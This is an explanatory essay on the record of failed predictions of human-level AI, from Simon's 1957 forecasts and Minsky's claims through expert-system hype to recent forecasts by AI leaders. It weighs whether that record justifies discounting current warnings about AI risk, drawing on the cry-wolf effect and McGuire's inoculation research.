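# Failed AI Predictions and the Credibility of Claims That AGI Is Near

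## What does it mean to say that past AI hype has made people deaf to warnings?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary in how much they require. Since the 1950s, researchers, and later companies, have predicted human-level machines or something close to them, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Critics bring up that record when someone says that AGI is near. Some people who fear AGI respond that the public has learned from past hype to ignore the subject, and will still be ignoring it if the danger turns out to be real.

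An October 2017 discussion on the website MetaFilter gives a small example of this reaction. It began with a link to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI. The essay says that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive. A reader called zabuni asked whether AI hadn't had the opposite problem, since it had been "ten years away for much longer than I have been alive". Another reader compared it to nuclear fusion. Someone who had taken a degree in AI nearly twenty years earlier asked who had ever said ten years, because people in the field back then doubted that a program would beat a competent Go player within decades. Zabuni replied that the ten-year predictions belonged mostly to the middle and end of the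 last century, and added that preparing for a superhuman AI was about the same as preparing for an invasion by aliens whose technology nobody knows. That last objection doesn't depend on failed predictions, so people who cite them may also have other reasons for dismissing warnings.

Yudkowsky's argument is more about when people feel free to act on a warning than about when AGI will arrive. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. On Yudkowsky's reading, people in a group look to one another, see calm faces and fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone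 else has heard it. He expects no such signal for AGI, because any sign short of a working AGI will be open to dispute and experts outside the leading project will infer from the difficulty of their own work that AGI is far off. (In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away.) He concludes that anyone who waits for general agreement before preparing will start too late.

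Yudkowsky does not say here that AGI is close. He holds that hardly anyone can predict the timing of such a development more than a year or two ahead, so zabuni was rebutting a forecast that Yudkowsky did not make. But the reply does identify a weakness in his evidence. His two examples, the Wright brothers and Enrico Fermi, worked on technologies that did arrive, and such cases can't show how often a technology that people call imminent fails to arrive. Another MetaFilter reader complained that the essay had a couple of anecdotes and no discussion of how typical they were.

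### Claims, warnings and false alarms

An imminence claim is a public statement that AGI, or something close to it, will arrive within a few years. A warning is a statement that a harm may come and that people should act. People often make both together, but either can be made alone. An executive can promise AGI soon and expect only good from it, while Yudkowsky in 2017 urged people to start work on safety without committing to a date. Unlike a forecast that something will happen, a warning can be justified even when the harm is unlikely.

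The cry-wolf effect occurs when earlier false alarms make people respond less to warnings. Definitions vary a little. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study of tornado alerts by Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), defines it as distrust of the warning system, which false alarms may increase. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* also includes a lower willingness to act, which is a separate matter because people can distrust a siren and still take shelter. Lim and colleagues also distinguish the effect from complacency, the tendency to believe that a threat won't materialise and so not to prepare for it. Complacency doesn't require false alarms, so a public that had never heard an AI forecast might be just as unmoved by a warning. Tornado studies disagree on whether false alarms do weaken people's responses.

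Counting false alarms requires knowing when a warning has failed. A tornado warning covers a specific place and period, and meteorologists count it as a false alarm if no tornado occurs there during that time, even if one touches down elsewhere. The false alarm ratio is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings issued. Many statements about AI have neither a time period nor an agreed description of the event, so nobody can calculate a false alarm ratio for them.

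### How far the comparison with inoculation holds

People who say that hype has "inoculated" the public are using, knowingly or not, a metaphor from the psychologist William McGuire. McGuire thought that people protect their beliefs by avoiding counterarguments, which leaves them confident but unprepared to defend those beliefs, like someone raised in a germ-free room who has little resistance to disease. Hearing a weakened version of the opposing case, together with its refutation, should make them build defences.

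McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois with health maxims that hardly anyone questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale of agreement, students who read nothing averaged 12.44. A strong attack on the maxim brought the average down to 9.94. Students who had first read a refutation of the same arguments ended at 12.16, so the dose had protected them almost completely. When the attack used fresh arguments, though, the refutation did nothing: the average was 9.96. (Two earlier experiments, which left days between dose and attack, had found protection against fresh arguments too.)

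The basic result has held up. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment of McGuire's series with 679 students at Dutch universities. After the attack, belief fell by 1.40 points among the inoculated students, by 2.22 among those who had read nothing beforehand and by 2.40 among those who had read only supporting arguments. But on one of the two maxims, about antibiotics, the inoculated students did not differ reliably from those who had read nothing.

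The comparison with AI partly holds. Someone who heard a weak argument for imminent AGI years ago, and saw the prediction fail, has a rebuttal ready when they hear a stronger argument. If this is why people resist new warnings, McGuire's result suggests that resistance should be strongest against claims that reuse the old arguments.

The comparison with inoculation is weaker beyond that point. Nobody administered the failed forecasts as a treatment or chose how strong they would be. McGuire himself doubted that his findings would carry over to controversial beliefs, whose holders already know that others will attack them, and beliefs about the date of AGI are highly controversial. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, a review of inoculation in health campaigns, also lists "threat" as one of the treatment's two main components, meaning that the person has to notice that the belief is vulnerable.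 A string of failed forecasts would seem to suggest to a sceptic that the belief is safe. In McGuire's analogy, that sceptic sounds more like someone raised in a germ-free room, who has built up no resistance, than someone who has been vaccinated.

The largest difference is that a failed forecast is evidence about the people who made it and the methods they used. McGuire told his students afterwards that he had written the messages as propaganda, without regard to the evidence, so the students' resistance had no bearing on whether annual chest X-rays were a good idea. A listener who trusts forecasters less after they fail may have learned something from the failure. Calling that listener inoculated leaves open whether the resistance is a defect.

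### Three claims inside one complaint

"Hype has made people deaf" can mean that people discount claims that AGI is near because earlier ones failed. This causal claim is hard to establish. Zabuni's comment shows that at least one person gives the failures as a reason. To show that the failures are the cause, a researcher would have to find that people who know about the old forecasts respond less to new claims than otherwise similar people who don't, or that the same people responded more before the forecasts failed.

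The claim can also mean that people are right to discount warnings or, when it comes from someone issuing them, that people are wrong to do so. Surveys of public opinion can't show whether the discount is justified. That depends on the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is how much more probable a confident announcement is if AGI is near than if it isn't. If researchers and companies would make such announcements in either case, the announcements deserve little weight.

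The statement can also be meant as advice that people who warn about AI should speak differently. This doesn't follow from either of the other claims alone. Even if listeners are wrong to stop listening, a speaker who wants them to act still has to deal with the fact that they have stopped.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a short fable that circulated among effective altruists, combines three claims that are easily confused: people discount warnings, they are wrong to, and they are the ones who should change. A boy calls out that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come, find no wolf and call him an alarmist. The next day only some of them come, and again there is no wolf. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. The moral is that the villagers should have asked how probable the wolf was and whether that was enough to justify precautions.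 A commenter pointed out that who is at fault depends on what the boy shouts. If he says each day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening, the villagers have misunderstood him. If he shouts that a wolf is in the village whenever he puts the odds above 5%, they are ignoring him as people ignore car alarms, and he ought to change.

### Four kinds of statement that critics pool

*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), published by the British campaign Pull the Plug, lists predictions about AI taking people's jobs, imminent and unimaginable risks, and loss of control, alongside older predictions by Bill Gates on the end of spam, Mark Zuckerberg on life in the metaverse, and Elon Musk on a man on Mars within ten years. Jones writes of the AI predictions that "none of that has come to pass", and judges the older ones the same way. One of the links goes to a May 2023 newspaper report on industry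 leaders who warned that AI poses a risk of extinction. Grouping promises with warnings can be reasonable, because if the same people make both, their failed promises are evidence about their judgement. But the predictions that failed did so in different ways, and some of the others cannot have failed yet.

Jones reports that Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. This was a promise of a product, or close to one, and such a promise fails if the product doesn't exist or doesn't do its job by the date given. Spam was still around after two years. Because the speaker usually has some control over the outcome, a missed deadline reflects on the firm's planning and candour, but is only weak evidence about what machines in general will be able to do.

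A dated capability forecast is a claim about what machines will be able to do by a given time, whoever builds them. Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. One reply was that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Scores at the time were 50 to 60%. The forecast had a test, a score and a deadline, so it would have been wrong if any program had reached that score in time. Critics of hype seldom list forecasts like this one, that something will not happen. A forecast of "AI in ten years" can be proved wrong only if the speaker has said what would count as AI.

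Predictions of catastrophe are harder to score. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger put the probability of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, and objects that such claims are nothing new. But the fact that such claims have been made before doesn't show that they were wrong. If Hubinger had said exactly 10% and humanity is still here in 2036, he would have given survival a probability of 0.9, while someone who saw no risk at all would have given it 1. The outcome would favour the second person by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1, which is very weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate.

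Years without a predicted disaster can count as evidence against the prediction, but that evidence builds slowly. Suppose the boy in the fable says there is a 5% chance of a wolf each day, and each day is independent. If he is right, two days without a wolf should happen about 90% of the time, but sixty in a row should happen less than 5% of the time, so by then the villagers would have reason to doubt him. If ten researchers each give a 10% chance of disaster in the same decade, that counts as one prediction, not ten. Often the warning has no deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but it gives no date by which this would happen.

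Critics can attack the reasoning behind a warning without waiting to see what happens. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the percentages guesswork that only looks like mathematics. If that is right, they are not valid measurements whether or not anyone dies, but that doesn't mean the risk is small.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed several precautions: deeper access to the leading laboratories for independent evaluators, coordination between companies, and international agreements between governments. The investor Michael Burry called the push to slow down "self-serving", according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.* He may be right about the motive, but the proposals could still be good.

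Such a call fails if the precaution was not worth taking given what people could know at the time. In forecasters' simple model of this choice, *C* is the cost of protecting oneself, *L* is the loss that protection would prevent, and *p* is the probability of the event. Protection is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is a hundred times the cost, a 2% chance is reason enough to act, and 98 of every 100 warnings issued at that level will be false alarms even though none of them was a mistake. The evacuation around La Soufrière in 1976–77 is an example. The eruption that the authorities feared did not come, but according to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, those who later assessed the evacuation still considered it justified. With AI, people dispute all three quantities and whether the proposed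 protection would work.

In the model, people do as the forecaster advises. Roulston and Smith (2004) instead let compliance fall as false alarms accumulate. A forecaster can then do better by staying silent until the probability is some way above *C*/*L*. This helps most when very confident forecasts are fairly frequent and the audience is moderately intolerant of false alarms.

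## What did AI researchers predict before 2019, and what happened?

Many of the failed predictions that critics quote against AI date from 1957 to 1970. In a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) read a number of them in their original context. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate what the best-known forecasts promised. Some of those forecasts failed as plainly as critics say, but a journalist probably invented one of the most famous.

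### Four predictions at a banquet

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, prepared with Allen Newell, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. It was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Operations researchers at the time worked mostly on well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Simon pointed out that most executive decisions are not well structured. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for instance, is searching for words. He believed that researchers were beginning to understand how people solve such problems using heuristics (rules of thumb that guide a search), and that computers could do the same. He, Newell and J. C. Shaw already had a program that found proofs of theorems, but he admitted that there were still very few successful programs of this sort.

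He then made four predictions for the next ten years, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020). He predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of qualitative statements about programs.

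The chess prediction is the easiest to check. Its deadline was 1967, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, forty years after the prediction instead of ten. *ComputerChess History*, written before Kasparov's defeat, attributes the failure to how badly the field had underestimated human thought. The music prediction is harder to settle because the answer depends on which critics one asks. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already producing music in 1957, and a competent judge told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting.

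Chess mattered to these researchers because, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. That belief turned out to be wrong as well. Simon's *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, a talk given about thirty years after the field began, explained that the strongest chess programs might examine several million branches before a move, while a human master seldom looks at more than about a hundred. The programs used speed to make up for their lack of chess knowledge. A computer could therefore become champion without much that would carry over to other tasks, such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

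The mathematician Richard Bellman, who shared the audience's profession, was unimpressed. In a *Letter to the Editor* of the journal, he mockingly offered forecasters the principle "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell (1958) replied in their own *Letter to the Editor*, where they said Bellman had accused them of being incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and set out to answer all three charges.

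Simon never took the predictions back. When a philosopher asked him for the reference in 1998, he replied that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He may have meant that the chess prediction eventually came true. But all four predictions specified "within ten years", and the chess prediction took four times that long. It failed on timing, which is what is in dispute when someone says that AGI is near.

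In the same talk, Simon also made the larger prediction that machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. He expected this "in a visible future" but gave no year, so nobody can say when the prediction failed.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in the anonymous online catalogue AGIRecord, dates the prediction to 1965 and its deadline to 1985. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960 and doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the passage goes on to list jobs that people would keep: operating earth-moving equipment, some manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that require meeting someone face to face.

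Simon's reason for the list was comparative advantage, which Langlois (2002) explains in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* using a manager and a secretary. Even if one person is better than another at both management and secretarial work, it can still make sense to give all the secretarial work to the second person if the first has a larger lead in management. By the same logic, people would keep some jobs even if machines could do everything, as long as the machines' lead was smaller in those jobs.

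This weakens Muehlhauser's reading. The jobs on Simon's list are an economic forecast, whereas he introduced the line about "any work" with the word "technologically". Both can be true, so the list doesn't show that he meant less than he said. Other statements he made in 1960 also count against that reading, and the historian Thomas Haigh quotes several in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, his column in Communications of the ACM. Simon expected that the technical ability to replace people in every function in an organisation would exist in "much less than 25 years", and that researchers would duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade.

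The economic forecast in Simon's 1960 essay did much better than the technical one. Langlois, who is dismissive of Simon's bolder claims about AI, finds that the essay's account of how people and machines would divide work holds up remarkably well. In a later talk, Simon remarked that professors and naval planners had proved easier to automate than bulldozer drivers. The technical forecast, that machines would be able to do any work a man could do, had not come true by 1980 or by 1985.

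### Good's moving date and Minsky's two sentences

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, thought that once engineers had a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) predicted the explosion for 1978 and estimated its cost at 10<sup>8.7</sup> dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. A few years later he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would exist before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

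In eight years, Good's expected date became sixteen years later. Good was more careful than Simon. He offered 1978 "for what it is worth", and his 1959 estimate applied only if someone succeeded within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He also gave ranges. The widest ended in 2004, and no one had built an ultraintelligent machine by then.

The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) stresses both the promise and the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine and suggests founding an association to deal with the dangers. Yet *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) had opened with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. A listener in 1970 who had tired of Good's predicted dates would have been tempted to dismiss his suggestion about the dangers too, although it didn't depend on his 1994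 forecast.

In 1961, Marvin Minsky, who founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33. This had not happened when he died in 2016, but he had said only that it might. He made a stronger prediction in 1967, writing that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" and few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s.

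The quotation most often held against Minsky comes from Brad Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The article quotes him as promising, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Two histories of the field report that Minsky denied saying this and wrote a rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the Stanford robot Shakey and had spent a good deal of time with Darrach, said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never showed him anything. The article also misspells the robot's name, gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald,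 and describes Shakey as ready to roam the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky later said that at the time he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that view is from 1981, and he found no copy of the rebuttal. The *Life* quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970, though nobody can rule out that he said something like it. Even without that quotation, Minsky is still responsible for the 1967 sentence, which he wrote himself.

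### Doubters at the time

These famous men didn't speak for everyone in computing. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI answered a survey about when computing systems would show adult human-level intelligence. Twenty-seven per cent said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. No such system existed in 1992, and hardly anyone would claim that one existed by 2022, so about three in five respondents had named a period that proved too early. Still, the largest group had chosen the most distant answer available. The survey doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were.

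Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was sceptical. He told a panel in 1961 that existing computers worked very differently from brains, and that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a new type of machine whose individual components had no simple function that anyone could describe. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all.

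At the same 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs disagreed with both McCarthy and Minsky, though he had said at the start that he was no expert on computers. Minsky was willing to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 1965. Dreyfus argued that people solve problems partly through abilities that the programs of the day lacked, such as sensing what matters in a situation before working through the details, and tolerating ambiguity. Success on simple tasks therefore did not show, in his view, that the same methods would scale up. Historians disagree about the report. Some say that Dreyfus was badly informed and that researchers rightly ignored him. Muehlhauser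 expected to agree with them, but after reading the report he thought its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus did write loosely, often saying that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods then in use.

Muehlhauser thinks he might well have been taken in by the forecasts himself after fewer than fifteen hours of reading and a few conversations with people like Simon and Minsky. More than forty hours of serious work, he thinks, would probably have brought him closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He concedes that he reads Dreyfus knowing how the next fifty years went. Even allowing for that hindsight, good reasons for doubt were in print before the forecasts' deadlines had passed.

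### Did the failures cut off the money?

The two documents at the centre of the usual history of the "AI winter" are more limited than that history suggests. In that account, broken promises led to the winter, a period in which funders and the public lost interest. If that is right, the 1970s are an early case of failed predictions making people stop listening.

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee sponsored by the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. American funding for translation projects dried up. But the committee was judging only machine translation, and researchers in other areas of AI kept receiving generous military grants.

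Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, wrote the other report for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He supported practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but he opposed funding ambitious projects meant to join the two in a new science of machine intelligence. Russell and Norvig write in their standard textbook that the British government based its decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities on his report. But Haigh points out that the council had commissioned it to justify taking money away from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill's criticisms may still be correct, but his report can't count as a disinterested assessment of AI researchers' promises.

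Funding also became harder to get in the United States, partly for reasons unrelated to AI. Members of Congress worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much influence over universities, and in 1973 they barred the defence research agency ARPA from funding work without a direct military use. ARPA had been the main funder of AI at MIT and Stanford. It had given out large sums without competitive review or a fixed list of results to deliver, so the laboratories it favoured had a lot of funding to lose.

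Haigh denies that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. In 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. The association grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to the AI group. References to artificial intelligence in English-language books also rose through the decade. TWiT's summary of an interview with Haigh describes the funding trouble as a "frost" at a few elite laboratories. Members of those laboratories later wrote the memoirs of the period, which may be why it is remembered as a winter for the whole field.

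Haigh's figures are for membership of an interest group, which can grow while the field's best laboratories lose grants. So the figures don't rule out a fall in funding, but they are evidence against the idea that people in computing had stopped taking AI seriously. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, even dates its "boomtimes" from about 1975.

According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from earlier overoptimistic predictions. In 1977, McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he estimated would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it might take five to 500 years.

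### The expert-systems boom

Enthusiasm in the early 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that each did one professional job. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote the specialist's reasoning as rules, tested them on sample cases, and went back to the specialist whenever the program made a mistake. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led much of this work, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly capable professional.

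The most prominent system was R1, also called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's requirements into a complete configuration for a computer system, a job that had previously needed a long review. The first version had 480 rules. By DEC's own account, R1 and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Nearly every large American corporation soon had its own AI group.

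Governments also invested in AI. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. The United States responded with a research consortium and, in 1983, the military's Strategic Computing Initiative, whose test cases included self-driving vehicles. Britain restored funding that it had cut after the Lighthill report. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

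AI researchers were already discussing the danger of a collapse in 1984. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel on the subject at the field's American conference that year. In it, Drew McDermott of Yale, who did not work on R1, described a worst case for the next five years. The military's vehicles would fail to run, the Fifth Generation would achieve little, every start-up would fail, the big companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", but he didn't think it was very likely.

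Roger Schank, also of Yale, explained how it might happen. Large firms were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups disappointed, the firms' presidents would complain to officials well above the ones who funded research. Schank also said that a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much, and he had answered that he could do everything he had promised in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." Ron Ohlander, who represented the military's research agency, thought government funding would probably continue because the people in charge were level-headed.

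What followed was close to McDermott's worst case, as Haigh recounts in a later Communications of the ACM column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. The military gave up its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted its computing money towards numerical work. The market for expert-system software collapsed because firms that had bought programs to replace experts found that they needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems. Their salaries would come to a fraction of $40 million, so DEC may still have come out ahead, but few other companies could afford such a team. But speech recognition progressed well, and military funding at Carnegie Mellon laid groundwork for later self-driving cars.

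Muehlhauser thinks this boom was about useful, narrow products and not about human-level AI. Most of the evidence supports him. Sellers of expert systems promised savings, which buyers didn't get once the systems became too expensive to maintain. A collection of published forecasts that he examined has only three predictions of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough, but it went on to describe how hard it was to get even simple programs to work and ended with a warning about exaggeration.

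The distinction between narrow and general AI was less clear than that. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which the American consortium funded from the mid-1980s, aimed to write down everyday knowledge as rules. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Cyc now has some 30 million rules and hasn't reached that point. Buyers could also expect more than sellers had promised. Schank told the panel about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert systems, believing that these systems already held everything a person knew and behaved just like that person. Muehlhauser's finding holds for what experts predicted in print, but a few anecdotes from a conference aren't enough to establish what the public thought those experts were promising.

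### New forecasters after 1990

For the next two decades, most academic researchers avoided giving dates. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that in 1993–95 the field's American society was still worried about an AI winter and wanted to predict "realistically" what AI could contribute over the coming decade. As late as 2011, founders of the field gathered at MIT and complained about how little it had achieved, according to MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011). Minsky asked why there were no robots to send into Japan's damaged nuclear reactors.

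The forecasts that did appear came largely from a small group of futurists who, according to Muehlhauser, met on mailing lists or corresponded with people who did. They discussed the "singularity", roughly the point when machines smarter than people take over technological progress. They knew about the earlier failures. In 1997 someone sent one of the lists a message titled *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, because members were making so many predictions of their own.

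Moravec estimated the computing power of a human brain and then worked out when machines would reach it. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected a $10 million supercomputer to do so before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers did reach his figure before 2010, but the conclusion he drew from the hardware forecast failed because nobody had software that would make a supercomputer think like a person. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, reasoned similarly. He expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which means holding a written conversation so well that a judge can't tell it from a person, and he expects the singularity in 2045.

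Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said without giving a date that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, smarter ones would soon follow.

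Yudkowsky once gave dates too, although he refused to in his 2017 essay on fire alarms. Around 2001, the institute he had helped found guessed that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably in about 2008 or 2010. In 2006 Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, gave a talk promising the singularity in ten years "if we really, really try". The ten years passed without a singularity, but the condition makes his prediction hard to disprove, because he can reply that people didn't try hard enough.

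In 2011, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg told the blogger Alexander Kruel that there was a 10% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. No such machine appeared by 2018, which was consistent with his forecast because he had given that outcome a 90% chance.

### The dated forecasts of human-level AI

The table leaves out the *Life* quotation and the four predictions from 1957, which were about particular tasks. Where a forecaster gave a period instead of a year, the date is the year of the forecast plus that period.

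| Forecaster | Forecast | Date given | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Failed |
| Good, 1962 | A machine that starts an explosion in science | 1978 | Failed |
| Good, mid-1960s | Ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | 2000 | Date passed; he gave only better than even odds |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | A generation, so the 1990s | Failed |
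| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human-level computing power for $10 million | 2010 | Hardware arrived, human-level intelligence didn't |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023; at the latest 2030 | First date missed, second still open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Turing test; singularity | 2029; 2045 | Open |
| Yudkowsky's institute, about 2001 | AI that surpasses humans | 2005–2020 | Failed |
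| Goertzel, 2006 | Singularity, if people try hard enough | 2016 | Date passed, condition disputable |
| Legg, 2011 | Roughly human-level AI, even odds | 2028 | Open |

Anyone who has heard that experts have promised thinking machines every decade since the 1950s might expect a longer list of failures. The gap between 1970 and 1988 is especially striking, because it includes the whole rise of expert systems. Muehlhauser's breakdown of the collection shows how few people were responsible for the forecasts in it. Of 65 forecasts by individuals, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971, 18 from the 1990s futurists, and 23 from people whom Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. That leaves 19 from everyone else. (Muehlhauser prints 29, which doesn't fit his total or his statement that the three groups account for about 70%.)

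The true number of forecasts is certainly higher than the collection suggests, because Muehlhauser found several more in his reading that belonged in it. Contractors for Yudkowsky's institute assembled the collection, and they may have found mostly forecasts that were familiar in their own circles. Muehlhauser also notes that most early AI publications don't mention timing, so researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

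Even a few failed predictions can be damaging when they come from leading experts. Simon and Minsky both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and ran two of the field's three leading laboratories. They knew as much about the programs of their day as anyone, but both expected machines to match most human intellectual work decades before any machine could.

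## How have recent forecasts by AI leaders turned out?

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made predictions about machines ten years or more in the future. Today's AI company leaders often predict only months ahead, so the deadlines for several of their claims have already passed. Most of the well-known ones did not come true on time. Over the same period, forecasts of AI systems' scores on standard tests were more often too low than too high.

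AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that logs prominent predictions, had graded five of its twelve entries by August 2026 and counted four as misses. The sample is small, and each verdict depends on how someone turned a spoken statement into a testable prediction.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Joshua Gans, an economist in the audience, recalls that neither of the other AI researchers on stage objected, and that he found the argument compelling himself.

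Critics usually leave out the end of Hinton's statement. The podcast site Data Skeptic quotes him as adding that "it might be ten years". A forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, uses the ten-year period to judge the prediction and sets the deadline at November 2026.

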